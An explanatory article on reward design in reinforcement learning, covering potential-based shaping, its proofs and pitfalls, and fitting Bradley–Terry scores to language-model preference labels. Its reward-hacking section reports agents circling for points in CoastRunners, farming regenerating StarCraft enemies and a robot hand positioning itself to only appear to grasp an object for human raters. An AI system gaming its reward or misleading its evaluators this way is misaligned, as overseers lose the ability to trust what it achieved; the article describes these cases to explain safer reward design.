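# Language Model Preferences as a Potential-Based Shaping Reward in Reinforcement Learning

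## Where an agent's reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. People have usually computed it with either a formula they wrote or a model trained on human judgements of the agent's behaviour. More recently, researchers have used language models to judge the behaviour, along with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Whether this works depends a good deal on how researchers convert the model's judgements into rewards.

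### The parts of the problem

One example is DoorKey, a small grid world in MiniGrid, a widely used collection of test environments. Two rooms share a wall with a locked door. The agent starts in the room with the key and has to fetch the key, open the door and reach a goal square in the other room.

The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. It includes where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is, whether the agent holds it, and whether the door is open. It must also include everything about the past that affects what can happen next. An agent at the locked door with the key is in a different state from an agent at the same spot without it. An agent may see only part of the state. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a view of only seven by seven squares.

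An *action* is a move the agent can make at each step. DoorKey has seven, including turning, stepping forward, picking up an object, dropping it and opening a door. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in every state, and learning means changing the policy. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

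The agent does not simply go for the largest next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.99, a common choice. At that value, a reward of 1 on the 20th step adds 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, to the return at the start, and the same reward on the 100th step adds about 0.37. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return from every starting state. If the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, an optimal policy takes the shortest route by way of the key and the door, since any detour delays the reward. Several policies can be optimal, for instance when two routes tie for shortest.

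### Why a goal-only reward is slow to learn from

That reward of 1 at the goal is the *task reward*, which defines what counts as success. The benchmark's own version is slightly different, giving the agent 1 − 0.9t/t_max for success after t steps out of a maximum of t_max. The agent gets no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door, as *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

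A reward like this, zero on almost every step, is *sparse*. The agent cannot earn it without doing the task, but it is hard to find. A new agent acts more or less at random, and until it happens to reach the goal, every episode returns zero, so the learning algorithm cannot use the rewards to tell which actions are better. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains why an agent is so unlikely to reach the goal by chance in DoorKey. The pick-up action works only in the very few states where the agent stands directly in front of the key, and the open action works only in the single state where it stands in front of the door with the key in hand.

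These chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a random agent gets the key in one episode out of ten, opens the door in a tenth of those, and finds the goal in a tenth of those again. It then receives a reward about once in a thousand episodes. That reward comes only after many steps, most of them unnecessary, and doesn't indicate which ones mattered.

Wang and colleagues trained agents for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a standard algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. They measured the success rate over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs. With only the goal reward, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid but only 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid. Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, at three different strengths, gave at most 0.9% success on the larger grid. The agent seems to need some indication of which unfamiliar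 states are worth reaching.

### Writing the hints by hand

The oldest remedy is for a person to supply that indication. A *dense* reward gives information on most steps, and *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) defines one for this task. The agent gets 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also gains 0.01 for each step towards its current target and loses 0.01 for each step away. Wang and colleagues raised the success rate on the 8×8 grid from 2.3% to 100% with a hand-designed reward whose bonuses they had tuned.

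The remedy works when the formula is right, but getting it right is harder than it looks. MiniGrid agents can drop objects, so if the programmer forgets to give the key bonus only once, the agent can keep dropping the key and picking it up again. Five pick-ups earn as much reward as reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in reward code written by a language model. The code gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward, so fifty steps earned as much as reaching the goal, before discounting. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task in only about 5% of episodes.

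*Reward hacking* is earning high reward in a way that the reward's designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the reward was the game's own score, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, and the agents learned to let enemies with regenerating shields recover so that they could damage them again.

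The dungeon game NetHack shows why designers take such risks. Winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone gives agents no usable signal, so researchers commonly train them on the game score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or both put all policies in the same order. For other pairs, the result shows that hacking is possible, but it does not show whether a given agent will learn to do it in training. A carefully built bonus can avoid the problem by keeping all policies in the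 same order as under the true reward.

Without such a guarantee, designers use trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards. All eight teams had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with the agent's driving. A hand-designed reward can even hurt performance. The one Wang and colleagues used on a four-room navigation task lowered success from 27.2% to 17.7%.

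Established benchmarks can also reward the wrong behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes scripts that make a simulated humanoid hop while facing backwards, or rock in place, and still earn at least 75% of the reward for walking or crawling. Language models can now write and revise reward formulas, often better than people, but this makes the process faster without fixing the problem. In the same study, a policy produced this way scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

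### Learning the reward from human comparisons

The other established remedy relies on the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot write a formula for it. An annotator compares two short clips of the agent, or two states, and picks the better one. This choice is called a *preference label*. Researchers train a network, the reward model, on many such labels, and it can then score behaviour that nobody has looked at. The agent receives this score as its reward. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies have used it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

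The main drawback of learning a reward model from human rankings is the labour. A person has to make each ranking, and *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that an accurate reward model needs a large number of them.

Agents can also hack rewards that come from human judgments. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, a robot hand had to grasp an object while people compared video clips of its attempts, all filmed from one angle. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers stopped this particular trick by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

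Still, people can judge how a task should be done as well as whether it is finished, and formulas tend to leave out the how. People don't always agree about it, though. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated clips of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. The study is very small, but the gap suggests that there is not always a single human judgment for a machine to match.

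### A language model as the annotator

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) reduces the labour of annotation by having a language model answer the comparison questions instead of a person. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. Lin and colleagues did this in grid worlds much like DoorKey. They drew pairs of consecutive states at random and asked the model to rank the two states in each pair, given a description of the environment, the task in plain words ("Go to the green goal") and some worked examples. They used 3,500 pairs for the grid with one locked door.

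In the key-and-door task, the model only has to rank an agent with the key as further along than an agent without it, and general knowledge about keys and doors should be enough for that. Nobody has to decide whether getting the key should earn a reward of 0.2 or 0.3.

Language models make mistakes, and a score fitted to their answers can reproduce those mistakes. RLHF usually gives the agent the score itself as a reward at every step. Lin and colleagues warn that errors in the score can then slow exploration or trap the agent in poor behaviour, so they reward changes in the score instead.

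In outline, a language model compares two states at a time and picks the one closer to completing the task. A network called the *score model* learns to give each state a number, σ(s), so that the states the language model prefers tend to get higher numbers. The agent earns reward when it moves to a state with a higher score and loses reward when it moves to one with a lower score.

Under such a rule, an agent no longer gains reward by walking in circles, at least before discounting, because it loses whatever it gained on the way when it returns to where it started. The 0.01 for each step in the hand-designed DoorKey reward works in much the same way as long as the target doesn't move, but it uses measured distance instead of the language model's preferences.

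Does a shaping reward based on a language model's preferences keep the agent on the intended task? The model's answers are sometimes wrong, and the theorem usually cited in support, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, covers only shaping rewards of one exact form. Does using the model also save human work without losing what human judgement supplied?

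## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees

One of the failures that led to the 1999 theorem occurred when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and did not penalize it for moving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, earning reward while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest of each circle.

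Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move to the right then earns 2 and a move to the left still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps right and back again. By repeating this forever, it can accumulate more than any finite reward at the goal.

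Subtracting 3 for every move to the left fixes this. A move left then gives a reward of −4, and stepping right and back gives −2 in total, the same as two moves without the bonus. The agent keeps the extra 3 only for each step of net progress to the right.

### Paying for changes in potential

Klassen's repair amounts to giving each position a number, which rises by 3 with every step to the right, and paying the agent the change in that number. The number is the *potential*, Φ(s), and it expresses how promising a state is. With discounting, the *shaping term* for a move from state s to state s′ is

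F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent learns from the task reward plus this term. The γ is there for a reason. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on arriving in s′ and gives back Φ(s′) when it leaves, one step later. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, so the two amounts cancel exactly.

In DoorKey, a designer could assign a potential of 1 to states where the agent has no key, 2 to states where it holds the key and 3 to states where the door is open. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 for picking up the key and 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01 for dropping it. If the agent drops the key one step after picking it up, the discounted total is 0.98 − 0.99 × 1.01, or about −0.02. The agent therefore loses a little shaping reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, whereas a simple bonus for each pickup would reward it for doing so.

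Over any loop of n steps that starts and ends in the same state s, the discounted shaping terms add up to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). Without discounting, this sum is zero. When γ is just below 1 and the loop is short, it is close to zero, a small loss if Φ(s) is positive and a small gain if Φ(s) is negative. The agent can't exploit this gain, and the proof below shows why.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a shaping term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. This holds for any potential that is a function of the state, even a very bad guess.

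The quickest proof follows a single episode through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and adds up the shaping terms with their discounts:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) from step 1 cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in step 2, the γ²Φ(s₂) from step 2 cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in step 3, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

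γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and takes the first part with it. The return with shaping, G′, is then the ordinary return minus a fixed amount:

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted when it starts in s₀. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every episode that starts there, and so from the expected return of every policy. If one policy had a higher expected return than another before shaping, it still does, by the same margin.

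As a simple example, suppose each stage of a DoorKey episode takes one action and the goal has a potential of 0.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping term | Discount | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key (potential 1 to 2) | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Open the door (2 to 3) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.9603 |
| Reach the goal (3 to 0) | 1 | −3 | 0.9801 | −1.9602 |
| Total | | | | −0.0199 |

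Without shaping, the return would be 0.9801, so shaping lowers it by exactly 1, the potential of the starting state. An agent that picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again reaches the goal two steps later. Shaping lowers its return from 0.9606 to −0.0394, also by 1. The direct route's return is 0.0195 higher with or without shaping.

The same sum shows that the agent can't gain by going round a loop when potentials are negative. From a state s onwards, the remaining shaping terms add up to −Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. Going round a loop first delays that amount, and discounting then reduces it by exactly the shaping reward the agent collected on the loop.

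Klassen gives another proof using *Q-values*. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, so the optimal Q-values with shaping are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which leaves the best action unchanged.

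As Klassen points out, the identity holds for every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. This matters because trained agents seldom reach the exact optimum. The identity also means that the shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the task reward, which is one of the two cases in which Skalse and colleagues found that a substitute reward is unhackable. But it is unhackable only relative to the task reward. If the task reward has a flaw, a shaped agent still has an incentive to exploit it.

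### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus depends on the state, the action and the next state, and no potential produces it, then there is an environment and a task reward for which the bonus makes a suboptimal policy look optimal.

With a potential, the total shaping along a route depends only on where the route starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes. A bonus that doesn't come from a potential could give 2 more on one route than on another of the same length between the same two states. If the task reward favours the second route by 1, the agent will still choose the first, even though it is worse for the task.

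The converse applies only when the designer assumes nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what the task reward is, a condition people often leave out. In a particular environment, many other bonuses may also preserve the optimal policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) makes this point about the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which some methods based on language models use. If the agent discounts future rewards, the designer would have to fit this bonus to the environment's transition probabilities to be sure of preserving the optimal policy.

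Researchers have found wider classes of safe bonuses by making more assumptions. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues that corrects an exploration bonus at every step, using the agent's own estimates of its future reward. The guarantee holds if training settles on stable policies. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with sparse rewards, the method kept the benefit of the bonus, while corrections in the style of potential-based shaping did no better than exploration without a bonus. Potential-based shaping is therefore the safe choice when little is known about the environment, but it isn't always the most useful one.

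### What happens at the end of an episode

The proof dropped the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) because γᵀ shrinks to zero. That works only if the potential is *bounded*, meaning its size never exceeds some fixed limit. A potential that doubled at every step would grow much faster than 0.99ᵀ shrinks. A potential over a finite number of states is always bounded, but a designer who uses a formula or a neural network on an unlimited range of inputs has to make sure that it is.

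The other condition causes more trouble. Most training episodes end, and when one ends after N steps, the leftover is γᴺΦ(s_N). The agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so this leftover can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the worthless goal earns 1,000γ from the task reward and the potential together, and entering the valuable one earns 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent does better by entering the worthless goal.

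The remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode stops, even though a designer's instinct is to give the goal the highest potential. With a potential of zero at the goal, the shaping term on the last move cancels all the shaping reward the agent has collected on the way, as in the last row of the table, and only the task reward distinguishes one ending from another. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping term on the last move, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the leftover shaping reward then comes from the potential of the state just before the end.

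Reaching a time limit also counts as an ending. Suppose a DoorKey episode stops after 100 steps, and the designer has set the potential to zero at the goal but not at the time limit. An agent that opens the door and waits beside it until time runs out keeps a leftover of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 3, or about 1.10. An agent that reaches the goal on the 20th step gets only 0.83, so waiting becomes the better policy. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the potential as zero at the cut-off, whatever state the agent is in. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it mid-episode.

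As an exception, Grześ found that all the goals can share the same non-zero potential if there is no discounting and every episode is certain to end in one of them, because the leftover potential is then the same for every policy. With discounting, a shared positive potential would favour policies that end the episode sooner.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent is still learning, for instance by fitting it to new labels from a language model. The original proof assumed a fixed potential, and one published view was that the agent's policy could not converge until the potential had converged.

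Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is unnecessary if each potential carries the time at which the agent reached the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here the agent arrives in s at time t and in s′ at time t′. When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward subtracts the potential that state had on arrival, even if the designer has since revised it. The terms therefore cancel as before, and shaping lowers every return from the starting state by the same amount, Φ(s₀, t₀).

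To test this, they trained an agent in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 100. In one version, every state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from it. Neither potential converged. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the agents still learned the 41-step route, but more slowly than agents without shaping. The experiment illustrates that the guarantee holds even when the potential is random and keeps changing, but that shaping can still slow learning.

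Many modern algorithms use *replay*: they store past moves and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma points out that replay needs care when the potential changes, because the terms no longer cancel if the programmer updates the potential of s′ in a stored move but keeps the old potential of s. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the correct form. The agent then learns from a shaped reward that is valid at each moment but keeps changing, and the theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns from a reward that changes.

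### Shaping as a first guess

In some cases, potential-based shaping is the same thing as giving the agent a better starting point. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every state and action. After each move the algorithm corrects one entry, where α is a small number that sets the size of the correction:

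Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the error. It compares the old estimate with the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping terms. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both make the same first move. The shaped learner's error includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because that is part of its reward. The other learner's error includes the same terms because its estimate for the next state, which is discounted by γ, is higher by Φ(s′), and the old estimate it subtracts is higher by Φ(s). Both learners therefore make the same correction, and their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later move.

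The extra Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect the choice of a learner that compares action values. This holds for the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest value, and for the common variants that add some randomness for exploration. Given the same experience, the two learners behave identically.

This helps explain policy invariance. Q-learning finds the optimal values from any starting table if it tries every action often enough, so a potential can affect the course of learning but not its result. For a small table of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly instead of adding shaping terms.

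Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, because no initial table of Q-values can account for the later changes. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks or arbitrary learning algorithms. For example, the equivalence does not directly describe an agent trained with PPO, which adjusts its policy without keeping a table of Q-values.

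### Why shaping can still be slow

The guarantee concerns which policies are best once learning is complete, but how quickly an agent finds one depends on the potential. Wiewiora notes that when an agent's initial value estimates are below the true values, the time it takes to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A potential acts like a set of initial values, so a poor one can cause the same delay. There are fewer formal results on the benefits of shaping than on its safety. Bahrpeyma cites a 2022 analysis by Gupta and colleagues, who proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the experience one exploration method needs.

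In principle, the ideal potential is the optimal value V*(s), the highest expected return from each state. If actions have predictable results, the task reward and the shaping term then add up to 0 for every optimal action and to less than 0 for every other action, so the agent can tell good actions from bad ones without looking ahead. Finding V* means solving the task, so nobody has it in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough.

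Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made such estimates in grid worlds where each step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. When the agent only had to reach a goal, they divided the number of squares left to the goal by 0.8 and negated the result. When it also had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, they estimated the steps for the whole task and multiplied the estimate by the fraction of stages remaining. A designer could treat the key, the door and the goal in DoorKey as stages in the same way.

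Even the ideal potential, V*, can fail to help if the initial Q-values are too high or too low. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V* as the potential on a 25×25 grid and varied only the starting Q-values. The agent learned quickly when they started at 0, but had not learned the task after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. If all values start too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps many times, before it can tell which ones are good. If they start too low, whatever it tries first looks better than everything it hasn't tried, and it tends to stick with that.

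#### Small improvements can earn a penalty

A further difficulty comes from the discount factor in the shaping term. If a move raises the potential from Φ(s) to Φ(s) + δ, the shaping term is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 10, any improvement smaller than about 0.101 earns a negative shaping term. If the potential goes from 10 to 10.05, the agent has moved in the right direction but gets 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. At a potential of 100 the threshold is about 1.01, so if the potential is positive and rises towards the goal, the agent needs larger improvements to avoid a negative term as it gets closer. (Müller and Kudenko's text has this the wrong way round, but their formula gives the threshold above.) Multiplying all the potentials by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the threshold by ten as well. The shaping term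 is still positive only if the potential rises by more than about 1% in a single step.

Negative potentials have the opposite problem. At Φ(s) = −10, an agent that stays in the same state receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, and the reward is still positive if the potential drops by almost 0.101.

This is consistent with the theorem, because a fully trained agent accounts for the future value of the potential it holds. A new agent has not yet learned that value. If all Q-values start at 0 and the task reward is zero along the way, the first update to an action's value has the same sign as the shaping term. After a helpful move earns −0.05, the agent will therefore prefer any action it has not tried, and it has to unlearn this later. Neural network scores can cause this problem because they can differ very slightly from one state to the next.

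To deal with small improvements, Müller and Kudenko replace the potential with a fixed base raised to the power of the original potential. Whether a move earns a positive term then depends only on how much it improves the original potential, not on how high that potential already is. They used a base of 32 in all their experiments. With γ = 0.99, that would lower the improvement needed for a positive term to about 0.003 on the original potential's scale.

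#### Shifting the potential

Their main proposal, a constant shift of the potential, corrects for a mismatch with the starting Q-values and with any reward the task gives at every step. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This adds exactly b to the shaping term of every move between the other states and leaves the ranking of those states as it was. The right value is

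b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

where Q_init is the starting Q-value and r is the task reward for an ordinary step. With this choice, the first correction to an action's value goes up when the original shaping term is positive and down when it is negative.

They tested the formula on a grid where the agent had 250 steps to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-right one, with γ = 0.95. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, so its advice was perfect. When the task reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the shift given by the formula, which was −0.05, 0 or 0.05. Even with a potential this good, small shifts that are irrelevant under the theorem can greatly affect the speed of learning.

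A neural network's starting values are random, so the formula is only approximate. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill and the reward for every step is −1, so the formula gives a shift of about 1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential, which is a useful but imperfect guide. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 produced the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, all the shifts of zero or below that they tried worked better than no shaping, and shifts above zero made the agent fail almost immediately.

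The shift can cause a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential must stay at zero. On the grid with a reward of −1 per step and starting values of 0, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers every other potential by 20. Any move that ends the episode then earns about 20 extra, whether the agent has reached the goal or run out of time. Some training runs learned very quickly, but in others the agent got stuck returning to the place where time had once run out. The optimal policy was unchanged in theory, and with enough random exploration these runs would eventually have found it. Müller and Kudenko did not see the problem in Cart Pole or Mountain Car, but they advise caution with short episodes and with tasks where it matters which ending the agent reaches.

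Episode endings also limit how large a potential can usefully be. Müller and Kudenko show that if a task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the agent's value estimates start at 0, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise, reaching the goal for the first time can make the agent less likely to go there again. The DoorKey potentials of 1, 2 and 3 break this rule, and the winning move in the table above earns −2. Dividing the potentials by 4 would raise that to 0.25, so the agent's first success would make it more likely to go to the goal again.

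## From a model's comparisons to a potential

The guarantee in the last section holds for any potential, but a designer needs one that guides the agent toward better states. The designer can derive one from a language model's comparisons of states.

A model's comparisons are easier to make sense of than its direct estimates of how far along the agent is. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has just found a clue it needs. The agent has clearly made progress, but it is hard to say what would make the task "0.63 complete".

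### Asking the model

Lin and colleagues collected all their labels before the agent began to learn. Besides the 3,500 pairs for the grid with one locked door, they drew 2,500 for a grid without a lock, 6,000 for a grid with two locks and 1,000 for each of three simulated robots. Each pair again consisted of two consecutive states, which the researchers described in words.

One of the robots is a cart that has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right. The prompt for it has four parts:

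- an explanation of the cart, the pole and the goal
- a worked example, in which the pole first leans to the left and then stands upright
- the new pair of states, described in the same way
- the question whether the move from the earlier state to the later one is a good transition

In the worked example, the answer is yes because the pole is now balanced, so "yes" means that the later state is better. (The paper's general description of the answers has this the wrong way round.)

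A person still has to decide what the model should compare. For a one-legged hopping robot, Lin and colleagues asked about speed, because the robot should move forward without falling. They think asking about speed is why the weaker language models encouraged the robot to go faster instead of just forward. With several agents, the person also has to specify in the prompt whose progress matters. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) describes each state once from each agent's point of view, so each agent gets its own score.

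Writing descriptions takes work, and some scenes are hard to put into words. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses camera images instead. Its method, VLM-PBRS, trains simulated robot arms to do tasks such as opening a drawer or a microwave. A vision-language model gets two images and a short statement of the goal. It describes what the images have in common, then how they differ with respect to the goal, and finally answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no difference. Describing the common elements first is meant to fix the model's names for the objects before it compares them.

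The same template works for every tabletop task, with only the goal changed. For a cluttered kitchen, the researchers added instructions to look first at the object the robot has to move, and to consider the distance between the gripper and the object only if the object is in the same state in both images. They also gave the model the location of the light switch, which is in an unusual place. Using images avoids translating the scene into text, but people still supply some knowledge of the task.

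Zhao and colleagues test agents that do household chores or school science experiments in text. They ask a model which of two *contexts* shows more progress, where a context can include the agent's earlier actions and observations as well as the current observation. Averaged over seven models and both environments, 92.5% of the answers were right. For the household tasks, however, the researchers left out pairs whose progress differed by 0.12 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models judge the small differences between consecutive states.

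### Fitting a score to the answers

The labels only say which state is better, so a formula has to connect them to numbers. Both Lin and colleagues and Müller and Kudenko use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that the annotator prefers state B to state A as

P(B over A) = exp(σ(B)) / (exp(σ(A)) + exp(σ(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(σ(B)) shows that only the gap between the scores matters:

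P(B over A) = sigmoid(σ(B) − σ(A)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as B's score moves further above A's.

Training adjusts the score model to make the labels it was given as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, the average over all labels of

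−log P(preferred state over the other state)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The loss is smaller when the score model gives a higher probability to the annotator's answer.

For a single pair, the best gap has a simple formula. Suppose a share p of the answers favour B, and write d for the gap σ(B) − σ(A) and q for sigmoid(d), the probability that the score model gives to B. The loss is then

L = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

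Its slope with respect to d is q − p. If q is below p, widening the gap lowers the loss, and if q is above p, narrowing it does. The minimum is therefore at q = p, where

d = log(p / (1 − p))

This quantity is the *log-odds* of the labels. If the answers split evenly, it is zero, and the two states get the same score. Lin and colleagues prove this case and build their method on it, since an evenly split pair then produces no reward. The gap grows faster than the model's confidence, although they describe the two as proportional. It is 0.405 when 6 out of 10 answers favor the same state, 1.386 for 8 and 2.197 for 9, and for 10 out of 10 there is no finite best value.

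Unanimous labels are common, because a pair that the model compares only once has only one label. In practice, training stops before the gap becomes very large. The network also tends to give similar scores to similar states, so conflicting labels for similar pairs partly cancel out.

#### Three states in a row

Suppose an agent can move from state A to B and then to C. The researchers ask the model ten times about each move, and 8 of the 10 answers favour B over A, while 6 of the 10 favour C over B. The fitted gaps are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If A's score is 0, B's is 1.386 and C's is 1.792, the sum of the unrounded gaps.

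These scores also predict how the model would compare A and C, a pair the researchers did not ask about. The gap between A and C is log 6, so the model should favour C over A about 86% of the time. If the researchers asked and got a different share, no scores could match all three shares exactly, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C. In the extreme case, the model could favour B over A, C over B and A over C, each by 8 to 2. No set of scores can represent this cycle, and the best fit gives all three states the same score.

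With the scores as the potential and γ = 0.99, the shaping terms are

- A to B: 0.99 × 1.386 − 0 = 1.372
- B to C: 0.99 × 1.792 − 1.386 = 0.388

Both moves earn a positive reward, and the one the model was surer about earns more.

#### The constant that labels leave open

Setting A's score to 0 was an arbitrary choice. Adding 100 to all three scores doesn't change the gaps between them, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities and the loss stay the same. More labels therefore can't determine which constant to add. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), studies this kind of ambiguity for rewards learned from several sources, including comparisons of trajectories. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

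The constant cancels in the plain difference σ(s′) − σ(s), so the agent gets 1.386 and 0.405 whatever the constant is. In γσ(s′) − σ(s), it acts like the shifts in the last section, and adding k changes every shaping term by −(1 − γ)k. With k = 100 and γ = 0.99, each term falls by 1, and the rewards become 0.372 and −0.612. The agent now gets a penalty for moving from B to C, although the labels are the same. The optimal policy doesn't change as long as the potential stays at zero where episodes end, but a shift like this can make learning much faster or slower.

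### Two ways to build the reward

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent the plain difference. They compare consecutive states, which suits this reward because each label is about the kind of move the agent will later be rewarded for. For a pair the model has judged many times, the reward is roughly the log-odds that the model called the move good.

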